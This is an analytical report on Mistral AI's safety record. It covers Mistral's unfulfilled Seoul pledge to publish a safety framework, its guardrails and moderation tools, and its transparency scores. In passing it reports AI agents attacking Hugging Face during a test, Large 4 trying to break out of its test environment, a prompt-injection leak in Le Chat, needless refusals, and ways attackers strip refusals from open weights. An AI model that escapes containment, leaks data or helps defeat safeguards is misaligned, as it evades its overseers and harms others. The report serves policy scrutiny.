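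His complaint about negligence is better than his complaint about motives, because outsiders can check it against what happened. Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, makes a similar point in the Clubic article, comparing the companies to a farmer who blames his escaped bull for the damage it did instead of his weak fences.

But if powerful companies adopt weak safeguards, someone should check those safeguards. Karpf shares much of Mensch's distrust but wants stronger public rules. He argues in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and that Amodei's evaluators are a poor copy of bank supervisors, who have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on banks that ignore them. Amodei has also moved in this direction, and by November he was writing that nobody should trust self-regulation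 by large tech companies as a complete solution.

Huang suggested a simpler remedy in which companies wait to release a product until they are certain it is safe, and the government stays out of it. That would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test of an unreleased model. Mensch's call for better containment does cover such tests, but containment also takes work, and a company in a race is under pressure to skip it. Amodei gives this pressure as one reason for slowing down. At the conference where Huang spoke, Amodei answered critics of other companies' safety records by saying that when one carmaker's brakes fail, every carmaker should stop and review its own practices instead of calling the rival dangerous.

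### Concentration, opinion and dependence

Mensch ranks the risks differently from those who want a slowdown. He told France Inter on 8 October that the main risk today is concentration, because two or three companies could come to control a technology that generates a large part of the world's economic growth (ABC Color). In February he had put AI's influence on opinion first. The two concerns are connected because the companies that issue the warnings already own tools that can shape opinion. A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day could slant the answers slightly, and its users would have trouble noticing.

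Decent evidence supports the concern about concentration. Alberto thinks two American companies now dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. The US directive that cut off two Anthropic models in June showed that a foreign government can interrupt the supply of models. In California in November, Mensch said that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to capture value "sector after sector". He accused them of using their customers' data to compete with those customers, and expected them to deny it.

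But he combines two separate problems. Too few companies might supply AI, and none of them might be European. Cheap Chinese models already ease the first problem but worsen the second. Ecosia, a German search engine, stopped using Mistral's models because they didn't meet its needs. Its chief executive said switching to Chinese models had halved its costs and improved performance overall, according to DCNews. If Mistral became Europe's only serious supplier, Europe would depend less on foreign suppliers but still depend on one company.

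"If we don't produce this technology, we'll have to import it," Mensch told France Inter. This is true almost by definition, so his argument depends on how dangerous it would be to rely on imports. A foreign government can cut off access to a closed model, as happened in June, but not to a Chinese model that Europeans have already downloaded. The remaining danger is that American or Chinese suppliers stop releasing newer models to Europeans, which Mensch warns could happen through export controls. Over several years this could matter a great deal, because a factory running on an outdated model would slowly become less competitive.

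People who call for a slowdown often share the concern about concentration of power. Amodei told Fortune that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power to train and run. According to Antena 3, Altman said in September that the public was right to fear both losing control of AI and a small group of AI companies imposing their vision on everyone. So Mensch's ranking of risks doesn't by itself justify rejecting a slowdown. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would reduce concentration by giving their competitors time to catch up, while one the leaders designed together, which is the version Mensch argues against, could increase it.

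The argument about opinion is also harder to use against a slowdown than it first appears. It is a reason to distrust what the leading companies say in public debate, but it does not establish whether slower development would make the tools less persuasive or spread them among more owners. Mistral's models answer questions too, so the same concern would apply to Mistral if it succeeded.

### Which of the three steps has Mistral answered?

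Amodei wants democracies to coordinate limits on the speed of AI development and common safety standards. Mistral has clearly rejected the limits, but its position on the standards is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that EU rules that began to apply in August 2025 already cover much of what Amodei asks for. Mistral has to follow those rules whether or not it agrees with him. Mensch also asks European governments to coordinate, but he wants them to help companies like his go faster.

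Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, have built a mathematical model of races that helps to explain this refusal. It has two players and, as The New Indian Express describes it, four parameters:

- the gap between the players' capabilities
- the size of the winner's advantage
- the cost of losing control, which may exceed the value of winning
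- the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win

Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the remaining case, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the player behind races to catch up. Cutting that player's supply of chips is not enough to end this, but it ends when that player comes to see a catastrophe as worse.

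The New Indian Express applies the model to the United States and China, but Mistral fits the sprinter's role fairly well because it is behind, expects large gains from catching up, and has a chief executive who dismisses the extreme risks. For a company with those beliefs, speeding up while the leaders slow down is the rational choice and need not be cynical. The disagreement about pace therefore stems largely from the disagreement about control. Someone who thinks better isolation will stop agents from escaping sees an extra year as time lost to competitors, while Amodei sees it as time to find out why the agents try to escape.

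Mensch's reported remarks don't directly address global coordination, but he could make a strong practical case against it. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei takes the Cold War SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. SALT worked because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. Ed Zitron, who runs a research firm, told the BBC that nobody had explained concretely what slowing down means, and that Chinese companies would use an American halt to catch up. These objections don't depend on the motives of the people calling for a slowdown.

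In his reported remarks, Mensch doesn't discuss embedded evaluators either, although this is the step most relevant to his own complaint. If his competitors are negligent, evaluators inside their offices would be well placed to prove it. Mistral could support them without committing to slow down. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July attack, opposes a slowdown but supports embedded evaluators.

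Anthropic can spend $1 billion on Accenture, but a smaller company like Mistral can't, so requiring evaluators could create the kind of barrier Mensch complains about unless smaller developers were allowed smaller teams. Secrecy is another difficulty. Zvi writes that even Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Mistral has less to hide because it publishes the weights of its largest model, but an evaluator who works like an employee would also see its training methods and its plans for the next model.

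## What did Mistral promise in Seoul, and did it deliver?

Mensch refuses to agree with his competitors to slow down, but Mistral had already promised to stop on its own under certain conditions. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that Mistral and fifteen other companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set beforehand. They also promised to publish a safety framework containing those limits before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

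Mistral missed that deadline, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework when evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026. Mistral's best defence is that the commitments cover only frontier models and that it had none.

### What the companies signed

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces from the official version, has eight numbered paragraphs. In plain words, each company promises to:

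1. assess the risks of its models throughout their life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them
3. explain which measures will keep the risks below the thresholds
4. lay down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all
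5. keep investing in its ability to do all this
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources
7. tell the public how it is carrying out these promises
8. explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks and the framework.

The second, third and fourth promises are the core, because together they commit a company to a decision before it knows the test results. The thresholds have to be precise enough for someone to assess whether a model has crossed them. A company should explain how it chose them, give examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable, and take advice from trusted parties such as its home government (in Mistral's case, France's).

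Companies may withhold some details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. That exception could cover the results of a test on nerve agents, for example, but it can't reasonably cover the whole framework, since the companies separately promised to publish one.

The text does not rule out open weights. Its security promises cover only unreleased weights, so Mistral could sign without giving up its business model. But the fourth promise is harder to keep with open weights, because people who download them can remove the safeguards.

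The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Four leading developers had made an earlier voluntary promise at the Bletchley summit in 2023, agreeing to let the British government's AI safety institute test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

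### What Mistral has and hasn't done

Three organisations have checked whether Mistral kept its promise. The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. METR tracks published frameworks, and in March 2025 its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral among the companies without one. Mistral was still in that group in December. The Future of Life Institute checked six months later, nearly sixteen months after the deadline.

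That was also the last thorough check. No announcement of a framework has surfaced since, but Mistral could have put one on its website without much publicity.

Mistral could also have written a safety framework and kept it private. It didn't answer a survey the Future of Life Institute sent companies in April 2026, which included questions about their safety practices and frameworks. Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU code have to give the AI Office a framework, so the office may hold a confidential one from Mistral. If it does, Mistral has set itself some limits, which matters more for safety than whether the document is public. But Mistral would still have broken its promise in Seoul to publish a framework.

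Mistral has done some of the other things on the list, such as red-teaming Large 4 with outside partners, which the signatories had agreed to do for severe threats. The public doesn't know which result would have made it withhold the weights.

Mistral had at least two findings that justified such a rule. It conceded that the model could make real attacks easier. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* also reports that Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. Mistral released the weights about three weeks later. This may have been a sound decision. The containment worked, which supports Mensch's view that good engineering can control agents. But people who download Large 4 may run it without any such containment, and a framework would have required Mistral to say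 beforehand whether that was acceptable.

### An example: the entry on biological weapons

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any company may copy. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code, and there is a French version. Its sections cover CBRN weapons, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and safety margins, among other topics. The entry sketched below is much shorter, and its numbers are invented.

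It would start with a scenario, such as a person with a biology degree but no experience of dangerous pathogens using the model to help produce one. Then it would set a threshold. For example, the risk could be deemed intolerable if the model raises such people's success rate by ten percentage points or more compared with using the internet alone.

To measure this, Mistral could recruit 100 suitable people and set them harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills. Half would use only the internet, and half would also use the model. If 5 people in the first group and 12 in the second succeeded, the success rate would rise from 10% to 24%. The model would have crossed the threshold, because that is an increase of 14 points.

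With groups this small, however, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 28 points, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The entry would therefore need a rule for unclear results. Mistral might treat the threshold as crossed whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds ten points. But with 50 people in each group, even a model that gave no help would probably be counted as crossing it, so Mistral would have to recruit more people.

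Trials like this are expensive, and the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run one on its flagship model. A minimal entry could instead use a written test of laboratory troubleshooting and state the score at which Mistral would either run a full trial or assume the model is dangerous.

The entry would have to settle a few more things:

- Mistral would test a version whose refusals it had removed, and which it had trained further on biology, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.
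- If the model crossed the threshold, Mistral would keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own servers, with filters. If the filters were not good enough either, it would not release the model at all.
- A named person would make that decision, and someone with no stake in the launch date would check it.
- Mistral would repeat the tests after any substantial further training, such as Large 4 received between its preview and its release.

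All this would fit on two pages. The tests would cost far more than the writing, but Mistral could publish the thresholds before running any tests.

### The other signatories

Four more companies have joined the original sixteen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 METR listed them as follows:

| | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
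| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Ten of the original sixteen signatories had therefore published a framework. Mistral was one of the six that had not, and it was the only signatory based in the EU. Nvidia had no framework in March 2025 but had one by December, so a company can still publish late.

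A company can also publish a framework without keeping the promise. Meta and xAI are on METR's list, but The Midas Project counted both among the ten companies that fell short in February 2025. The highest grade it gave was a B-, to Anthropic, and it found the risk thresholds vague at every company.

The most detailed study of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives the reasons and supporting passages for each score. It then weights and combines the scores.

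Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting thresholds and measuring risks against them | 17% | 28% |
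| Reducing the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Even the best companies do badly at setting thresholds, the part of a framework that matters most for the Seoul promise. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also kept discretion over whether to pause development, using phrases such as "may consider".

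The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. Nuclear power has had decades to develop its procedures, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They took the benchmark from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. They scored what companies promised in their documents, and a company can behave better or worse than it promised. The comparisons between companies are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

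The study makes the lack of a Mistral framework look like a smaller loss to the public, because a typical framework is vague and contains few firm commitments. The researchers conclude that current frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own procedures than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account. Cohere published a framework that scored 8%, but the study doesn't show that this makes Cohere's models safer than Mistral's.

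But the study also suggests that a good framework was feasible to write. Much of the gap between the median and the peer ceiling is in responsibility and oversight, where a company can improve without new science. For instance, it can put a senior person in charge of risk and give an internal auditor access to the decisions. Mistral could have copied these provisions from its competitors, since they are public.

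Publication also lets people notice when a company retreats from a promise. METR's *Published company policies* keeps the successive versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, so outsiders could see that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in the February 2026 version. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs too, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

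This is awkward for the companies that did publish limits, because the fourth Seoul promise contains no exception for competitors' behaviour. Mensch could fairly point out that some of the people now calling for a slowdown have weakened their own promises to stop, but he is in a poor position to do so. Mistral has never published any limits, so nobody can check whether its own have changed.

### Does Mistral make frontier AI?

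Mistral could argue that it wasn't obliged to produce a framework. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models don't meet that definition would have no frontier risks to report.

Read literally, the definition favours Mistral, because its Large 4 model does not match the most advanced models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines results from many kinds of task in its Intelligence Index. Mistral reports that Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model, but according to news.at, it acknowledges in the model's documentation that Chinese open models score higher. The leading closed models score higher still. Mistral's models were also generally behind the most advanced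 ones in February 2025.

Mensch's own claims are compatible with this. When he told CNBC in September that the American companies' lead was "not extremely large", he accepted that they had one. Mistral said that Large 4 was "closing the gap with frontier models" in coding, finance and some other fields, CNA reports, which implies that a gap remains. Mistral also uses "frontier" more loosely. Its announcement of the preview has a section headed "Frontier performance", and it described the release of the weights as "advancing the frontier of open models", but leading the open models isn't enough to meet the Seoul definition.

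Mistral's inclusion in the Future of Life Institute's index doesn't settle the matter either. The institute mostly picks companies with the most capable models, but it also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

Read literally, the agreement would bind very few companies, because only a few have a model that matches the best at any one time. Cohere, Naver, IBM and Samsung would have promised almost nothing by signing, although the UK government presented the agreement as a commitment from sixteen companies. Cohere and Naver evidently didn't rely on the exemption, since both published frameworks. A more natural reading is that the signatories promised to have rules ready for models at or near the frontier, and that they expected to build such models.

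Companies are also supposed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to set thresholds before a model reaches them. A company that waited until a finished model had matched the best in the world would therefore be writing its rules too late. METR offers a separate template for developers of "pre-frontier" AI, which a company that is still catching up could use.

The defence also weakens if Mensch is right about the competition. He predicted in October that Mistral would catch up with the American companies within months, and it would then need a framework even on the literal reading. If he is too optimistic, the exemption may last for years, but investors and European governments would have less reason to treat Mistral as a rival to the leaders.

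A broad index can also obscure a dangerous strength in one area. Large 4 is among the top five models on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, according to Mistral's announcement of the preview. It ranks that high partly because closed models refuse some tasks, but an attacker needs a model that is capable and doesn't refuse. A company could be well behind in general capability and still have good reason to set a threshold for cyberattacks.

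The exemption is a fair excuse for February 2025, when Mistral had less reason to worry about its own models, but a poor one for October 2026, when it released a model that it said could make real attacks easier. The signatories also agreed to explain publicly if their approach to the commitments changed. If Mistral believes the commitments don't apply to it yet, it could say so and name the level of capability at which they would.

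## What safeguards does Mistral apply, and what does it publish about them?

Mistral applies safeguards to the models it releases, but it has not published the conditions under which it would hold a model back. Large 4 refuses some requests by itself, customers can add filters, and Mistral monitors the service it runs on its own servers. Customers can adjust or leave out many of these measures, and Mistral has worked this way since its first model.

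### The first design left the choice to developers

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) presented the model of that name and a version trained to follow instructions. Mensch, Lample and Lacroix were among the co-authors. The paper treated guardrails as something a developer could "optionally enforce".

The Mistral team's main tool was a system prompt, which is text that the model reads before the user's message and that tells it how to behave. The prompt had four sentences, beginning with "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." The team tested the model with this prompt on 175 unsafe requests, and it declined all of them. They did not report how many it declined without the prompt, so the prompt's contribution is unknown. Even for requests of the same kind, 175 refusals in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%.

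The safety prompt made the model slightly less useful. On MT-Bench, a test in which another AI model grades conversational answers out of ten, its score fell from 6.84 to 6.58, or about 4%. With the safety prompt that Meta wrote for its own Llama 2 model, Mistral 7B fell to 6.38, or about 7%. Jiang and colleagues illustrated the difference by asking how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. With each model using its own maker's safety prompt, Llama 2 refused and Mistral 7B gave the command. The team chose this example, but needless refusals annoy customers and give developers a reason to switch a guardrail off.

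The team also tried using Mistral 7B as a moderator, asking it to label a request or an answer as acceptable or as one of three kinds of unacceptable content: illegal activities, hateful or violent material, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. If these results held, the model would wrongly flag 44 of every 1,000 acceptable prompts and let through about 6 of every 1,000 adversarial ones. That is a good result, though the team selected the test prompts itself. Here too, the developer was to choose which categories to filter.

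Mistral's API offered the safety prompt as a setting that developers could turn on. According to Mistral AI's *Changelog*, one version of the documentation gave the wrong name for this setting, and until January 2024 the API ignored names it didn't recognise. A developer who copied the wrong name would have had no safety prompt and no error message. Mistral fixed both problems that month.

The safety prompt has since become less prominent. As of 12 November 2026, Mistral AI's documentation on the subject, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, recommended newer tools and did not mention the prompt. The prompt never constrained people who downloaded a model, since they decide what text the model receives.

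### Refusals trained into the model

Developers don't have to switch on refusals that are trained into a model. Mistral has advertised this kind of training most for Large 4. The company reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, so about one in thirty still gets an answer.

The average refusal rate overstates the protection against a persistent attacker, who can keep rewording a request to find a version the model will answer. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would give even odds of at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model will refuse some requests every time and answer others every time, so this is only a rough guide.

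Mistral designed these guardrails to distinguish defensive security work from offensive work, news.at reports. But the model may have only the user's description of the purpose, and the user may be lying. Mistral partly addresses this by vetting people. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that outside testers were to access the model before its release through a separate, private API. Selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense also get a specialised variant, according to news.at. Vetting is sensible for a model on Mistral's own servers, but it is much less effective once anyone can download the general version and retrain it.

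The refusal rate covers only cyberattacks, so it is not evidence of how Large 4 responds to requests for help with a biological weapon.

### Filters around the model

In November 2024, Mistral began selling access to a separate moderation model that sorts text into categories of harm. In its announcement, *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), the company said that the same service already moderated its chatbot, Le Chat. It called system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments", meaning the products that customers build on its models.

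The first version had nine categories. The current one, from March 2026, has eleven: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous content, criminal content, self-harm, health advice, financial advice, legal advice, personal information, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). *Mistral Moderation 2411*, Mistral AI's entry for the older model, lists dangerous and criminal content as a single category.

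Since March 2026, developers have also been able to attach moderation rules directly to a request:

1. The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category that matters to the product.
2. The moderation model reads the user's request and gives it a score in each category.
3. If a score violates its threshold, Mistral's server returns an error and the main model never receives the request.

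The developer controls all of this. Developers can disable a category by setting its threshold to 1, and they get a custom guardrail only if they write rules for it. Mistral chose its standard thresholds based on their performance on an internal test set, and suggests that developers adjust them to their needs.

These rules check only the input. If someone splits a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, each part may stay below every threshold. A developer who wants to check the answers too has to send them to the moderation model separately.

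None of the eleven categories is specifically about cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, so a question about making a nerve agent would have to fall under "dangerous" or "criminal". Three categories cover medical, financial and legal advice. The list was evidently not designed with catastrophic misuse in mind, though it is sensible for a bank that worries its chatbot will embarrass it or give customers bad investment advice.

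Shieldstral, the filter that Mistral released in August 2026, is more flexible because developers write their own yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and supply the text or image to be judged. A developer could write a question about nerve agents or malware and apply it to a model's answers as well as users' requests. The filter computes a score by comparing how probable "yes" and "no" are as its next word. To teach the filter fine distinctions, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a very similar one.

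Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so cost is not a major obstacle for anyone who can already run Large 4. Mistral says it is still working on the filter's coverage of different languages and its reliability on long documents. Those gaps matter because Large 4 is meant to work in more than 160 languages and process up to a million tokens at once. An attacker could look for requests that Large 4 handles better than Shieldstral does.

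### Policies, accounts and agents

Mistral's terms of service forbid certain uses, set a minimum age of 13, and let the company monitor its products automatically to enforce the rules. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, quotes the terms in force in 2025. Those terms included abuse monitoring on the API, except for customers who had activated zero data retention, an option under which Mistral doesn't store their requests or the answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want that option, but a careful attacker would want it too, so the size of this gap in monitoring depends on whom Mistral allows to use it.

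Under the same terms, Mistral may also improve its safeguards by training on data that its moderation system has flagged, even when it would not otherwise train on that customer's data. Mistral publishes no figures on how often it flags requests or takes action against users.

The terms forbid anyone to bypass the moderation or probe Mistral's products for vulnerabilities. Read strictly, this ban covers a researcher who tests the chatbot in order to warn the company, but Mistral has acted on such warnings. In September 2024, it fixed a weakness in Le Chat after Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes reported that a disguised prompt could make the chatbot leak a user's personal data. In August 2025, it fixed another weakness after Microsoft researchers found that the lengths of the pieces in which an answer arrives could reveal something about its content. Mistral publicly recorded both fixes.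 An advantage of open release is that researchers can also test the open-weight models on their own machines without using Mistral's service.

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers who run closed models on their own hardware to keep the weights confidential and to tell Mistral immediately if anyone gains unauthorised access. The 2025 terms added that Mistral watermarks these models so that it can trace a leaked copy. These terms protect Mistral's property, but they also limit who can remove a closed model's refusals.

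Mistral's documentation gives some idea of the agent monitoring that Mensch says the company supplies to businesses. A developer can attach moderation rules to an agent when creating it, and they apply to every conversation with the agent unless a particular request overrides them. These rules check the text that goes into the model, but an agent does harm through actions such as deleting files or logging in to a server. Mistral's coding agent has a more direct safeguard. Since May 2026 it has been able to work remotely in a managed sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

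The business that runs an agent also monitors it, so monitoring does not protect other people if the business means harm.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks Large 4 to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to use against a hospital.

If the request comes through another company's app on Mistral's hosted service, that company's filter may stop it. An attacker with a direct account will not have set up a filter, but Mistral's own measures still apply. When it opened the preview in October 2026, Mistral said it would monitor access and automatically block malicious requests, particularly those related to cybersecurity, according to Journal du Net. If a request isn't blocked, the model may still refuse it, as it was trained to do. If the model does answer, Mistral may notice later and close the account. The attacker would still have the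 ransomware but would lose access to the model for repairing or improving it.

To use a downloaded copy, the attacker first has to rent powerful machines. Mistral's published examples for the model use eight graphics processors. The copy comes without filters or monitoring, so the only technical safeguard is the model's training to refuse. Large 4 will probably decline the first request, but the attacker can then train the refusals away or look for a copy from which someone else has already removed them, which leaves no technical safeguard. The licence still applies, but it won't deter someone who is about to extort money from a hospital.

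| Safeguard | On Mistral's hosted service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Mistral controls them | Present at first, but the user can remove them |
| Safety system prompt | The developer decides | The user decides |
| Filters | The developer's rules, plus Mistral's own blocking | Only if the user installs one |
| Usage rules | Mistral can look for violations | A licence, but Mistral can't see the use |
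| Account enforcement | Mistral can cut off a user | None |
| Agent monitoring | The business running the agent | Only if the user sets it up |

A user with good intentions, by contrast, could restore most of the missing layers. The hospital's own IT department could download Large 4, run Shieldstral beside it and keep its own logs, without sending patient data to anyone.

### The child-safety pledge

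Mistral's most detailed public promise about a single kind of harm concerns child sexual abuse. It made the pledge with two non-profits, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which builds technology against such abuse. The pledge, *Child abuse prevention* (undated, version online on 7 July 2026), commits the company to measures at each stage of a model's life.

Mistral promises to remove abuse material from its training data during development and report it to the authorities. It also promises to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in open-source datasets for training image, video and audio models, because a model trained on both can combine them. It says it will test whether its models can produce abuse material, as far as the law allows, and mark generated images and videos by default so that investigators can recognise them.

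Mistral has agreed to assess models and fix any problems before hosting them on its platforms. It promises to check both requests and answers for abusive content, release models in phases, and include a child-safety section in its model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. It has also agreed to review models it already hosts, keep its safeguards up to date, and publish progress reports.

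The pledge names a harm and commits Mistral to testing for it before a model goes online, both of which a safety framework for catastrophic risks would need. However, it sets no threshold, and some of the wording is soft. For instance, Mistral "will endeavor" to provide the information for developers, although the list of concrete measures includes the model-card section without that qualification. In July, the page also had a placeholder where a reference to Thorn's own summary should have been.

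Several of the promises apply only to Mistral's own platforms and can't cover downloaded copies of its models. Testing before release therefore matters most for open models, and outside tests of Mistral's Pixtral models have raised doubts about how well the company tested them. The promise about training data is hard to verify because Mistral keeps that data secret.

### What Stanford's transparency index found

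*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) rated 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It uses 100 yes-or-no criteria, worth one point each, covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. Seven companies reported on their own practices. For the other six, including Mistral, the researchers gathered public information, with some help from AI agents whose findings they reviewed by hand.

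The average score was about 41. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Mistral scored 18, for Mistral Medium 3, a closed model that it had released in May 2025. Stanford CRFM gives the reason for each point awarded or withheld, and the points add up as follows:

| Subject | Mistral's points |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0 of 20 |
| Computing power, training methods, cost and staff | 0 of 14 |
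| Risks | 0 of 5 |
| Measures to reduce risks | 1 of 5 |
| Other facts about the model and its release | 5 of 20 |
| Use, policies and effects | 12 of 36 |

The reviewers quoted Mistral's help page on training data: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company removed material such as instructions for making weapons. The reviewers found no list of the dangers Mistral had considered while developing Medium 3 and no results from testing for them. They gave Mistral only one point for reducing risks, for protecting the model's weights against theft. They found a moderation service, but no description of how Mistral had trained the model itself to be safer.

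The index measures disclosure, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. A company can earn points by making clear that it lacks a safeguard. Mistral got three of its 18 points this way. The reviewers inferred from its ban on vulnerability testing that it had no bug bounty (rewards for people who report flaws), no process for reporting flaws and no legal protection for researchers who look for them.

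Mistral's score had fallen by 37 points since 2024, the largest drop among the companies rated in both years. The researchers had changed many of the criteria in between, and Mistral left them to compile its report, while companies that write their own tend to score higher. These facts don't explain the whole drop, because the other companies faced the new criteria too, and Anthropic, which also didn't write its own report, lost only 5 points. Another likely reason is that Medium 3 is closed, since developers whose main model is open tend to disclose more.

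Mistral has disclosed more about its newer, open models. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page about Large 3, gives the model's size and the 3,000 chips Mistral used to train it. For Large 4, Mistral has published the weights, the size and the number of processors, and has said that it used its own data centres. Similar disclosures about Medium 3 would have earned Mistral several points, though not on risks or training data.

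Mistral's model documentation still has some gaps. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) checked Large 3 in April 2026 and found neither a paper about the model nor a datasheet describing its training data. It also judged that the model card was mostly about how to run the model, but this may be a mistake, because the link it cites leads to another company's model. *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page on Mistral's legal site, offers further documentation for download and classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model". According to news.at, Mistral's documents for Large 4 don't make clear how EU rules classify that model.

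### What outsiders looked for and did not find

Stanford's reviewers finished scoring before October 2025. For Medium 3, they looked for the following and found no public information:

- results of tests for dangerous capabilities or other risks
- the outside organisations that had tested the model before its release
- thresholds at which a risk would delay or stop a release
- an internal or external body that reviews models before release
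- a policy to protect whistleblowers
- statistics on how often Mistral enforces its usage policy

The reviewers would have given Mistral a point even for stating that it had no whistleblower policy, and likewise for the thresholds and the review body, but they found no statement either way on any of these. The list therefore doesn't show that Mistral lacks them. Its employees may have a whistleblower policy, for example, that outsiders have never seen.

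No criterion covered whether a named person is in charge of safety. The closest was an organisation chart of the teams that develop and deploy the model, with the number of people in each, and Mistral had published nothing of that kind. Someone may well hold the job, but outsiders could not tell from these findings who could delay a launch or how many people worked on safety.

The most recent evidence on thresholds is from June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute still found no safety framework. The rest of the list is more than a year old, and part of it is out of date since the release of Large 4. Mistral has published test results on that model's cyber abilities and refusals, and has said that outsiders tested it before the company released the weights.

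That would probably not have satisfied Stanford's reviewers on outside testing, because they also ask who the testers were, on what terms they worked and whether they were paid. news.at does name one public body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, which according to Mistral is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities. It does not report that ENISA examined Large 4 before the release.

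## What harmful output have outside tests drawn from Mistral's models?

Outside testers have got Mistral's models to explain violent crimes, write text connected with the sexual exploitation of children, give information about chemical and biological weapons, and repeat Russian propaganda. Unlike the first one, the models now refuse most plain requests, but in tests from the first half of 2026 they still complied with disguised requests more often than rival models did. All these tests predate Large 4, for which Mistral advertises stronger guardrails.

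### Plain requests

Mistral released its first model in September 2023 through a torrent, which lets users share copies of a file with one another. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, soon published 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* combined his list with tests of its own, and reported that the model gave instructions for violence and for making drugs, and argued for ethnic discrimination. The model refused inconsistently, turning down one request about domestic violence but answering a closely related one, as one would expect if nobody had deliberately trained it to refuse.

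Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had said nothing about safety. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety evaluations or not disclosed them. After he posted his list, Mistral added a notice that the chat version of its model had no moderation mechanism. Mistral had also argued that open models let outsiders audit AI systems for flaws, as Röttger did.

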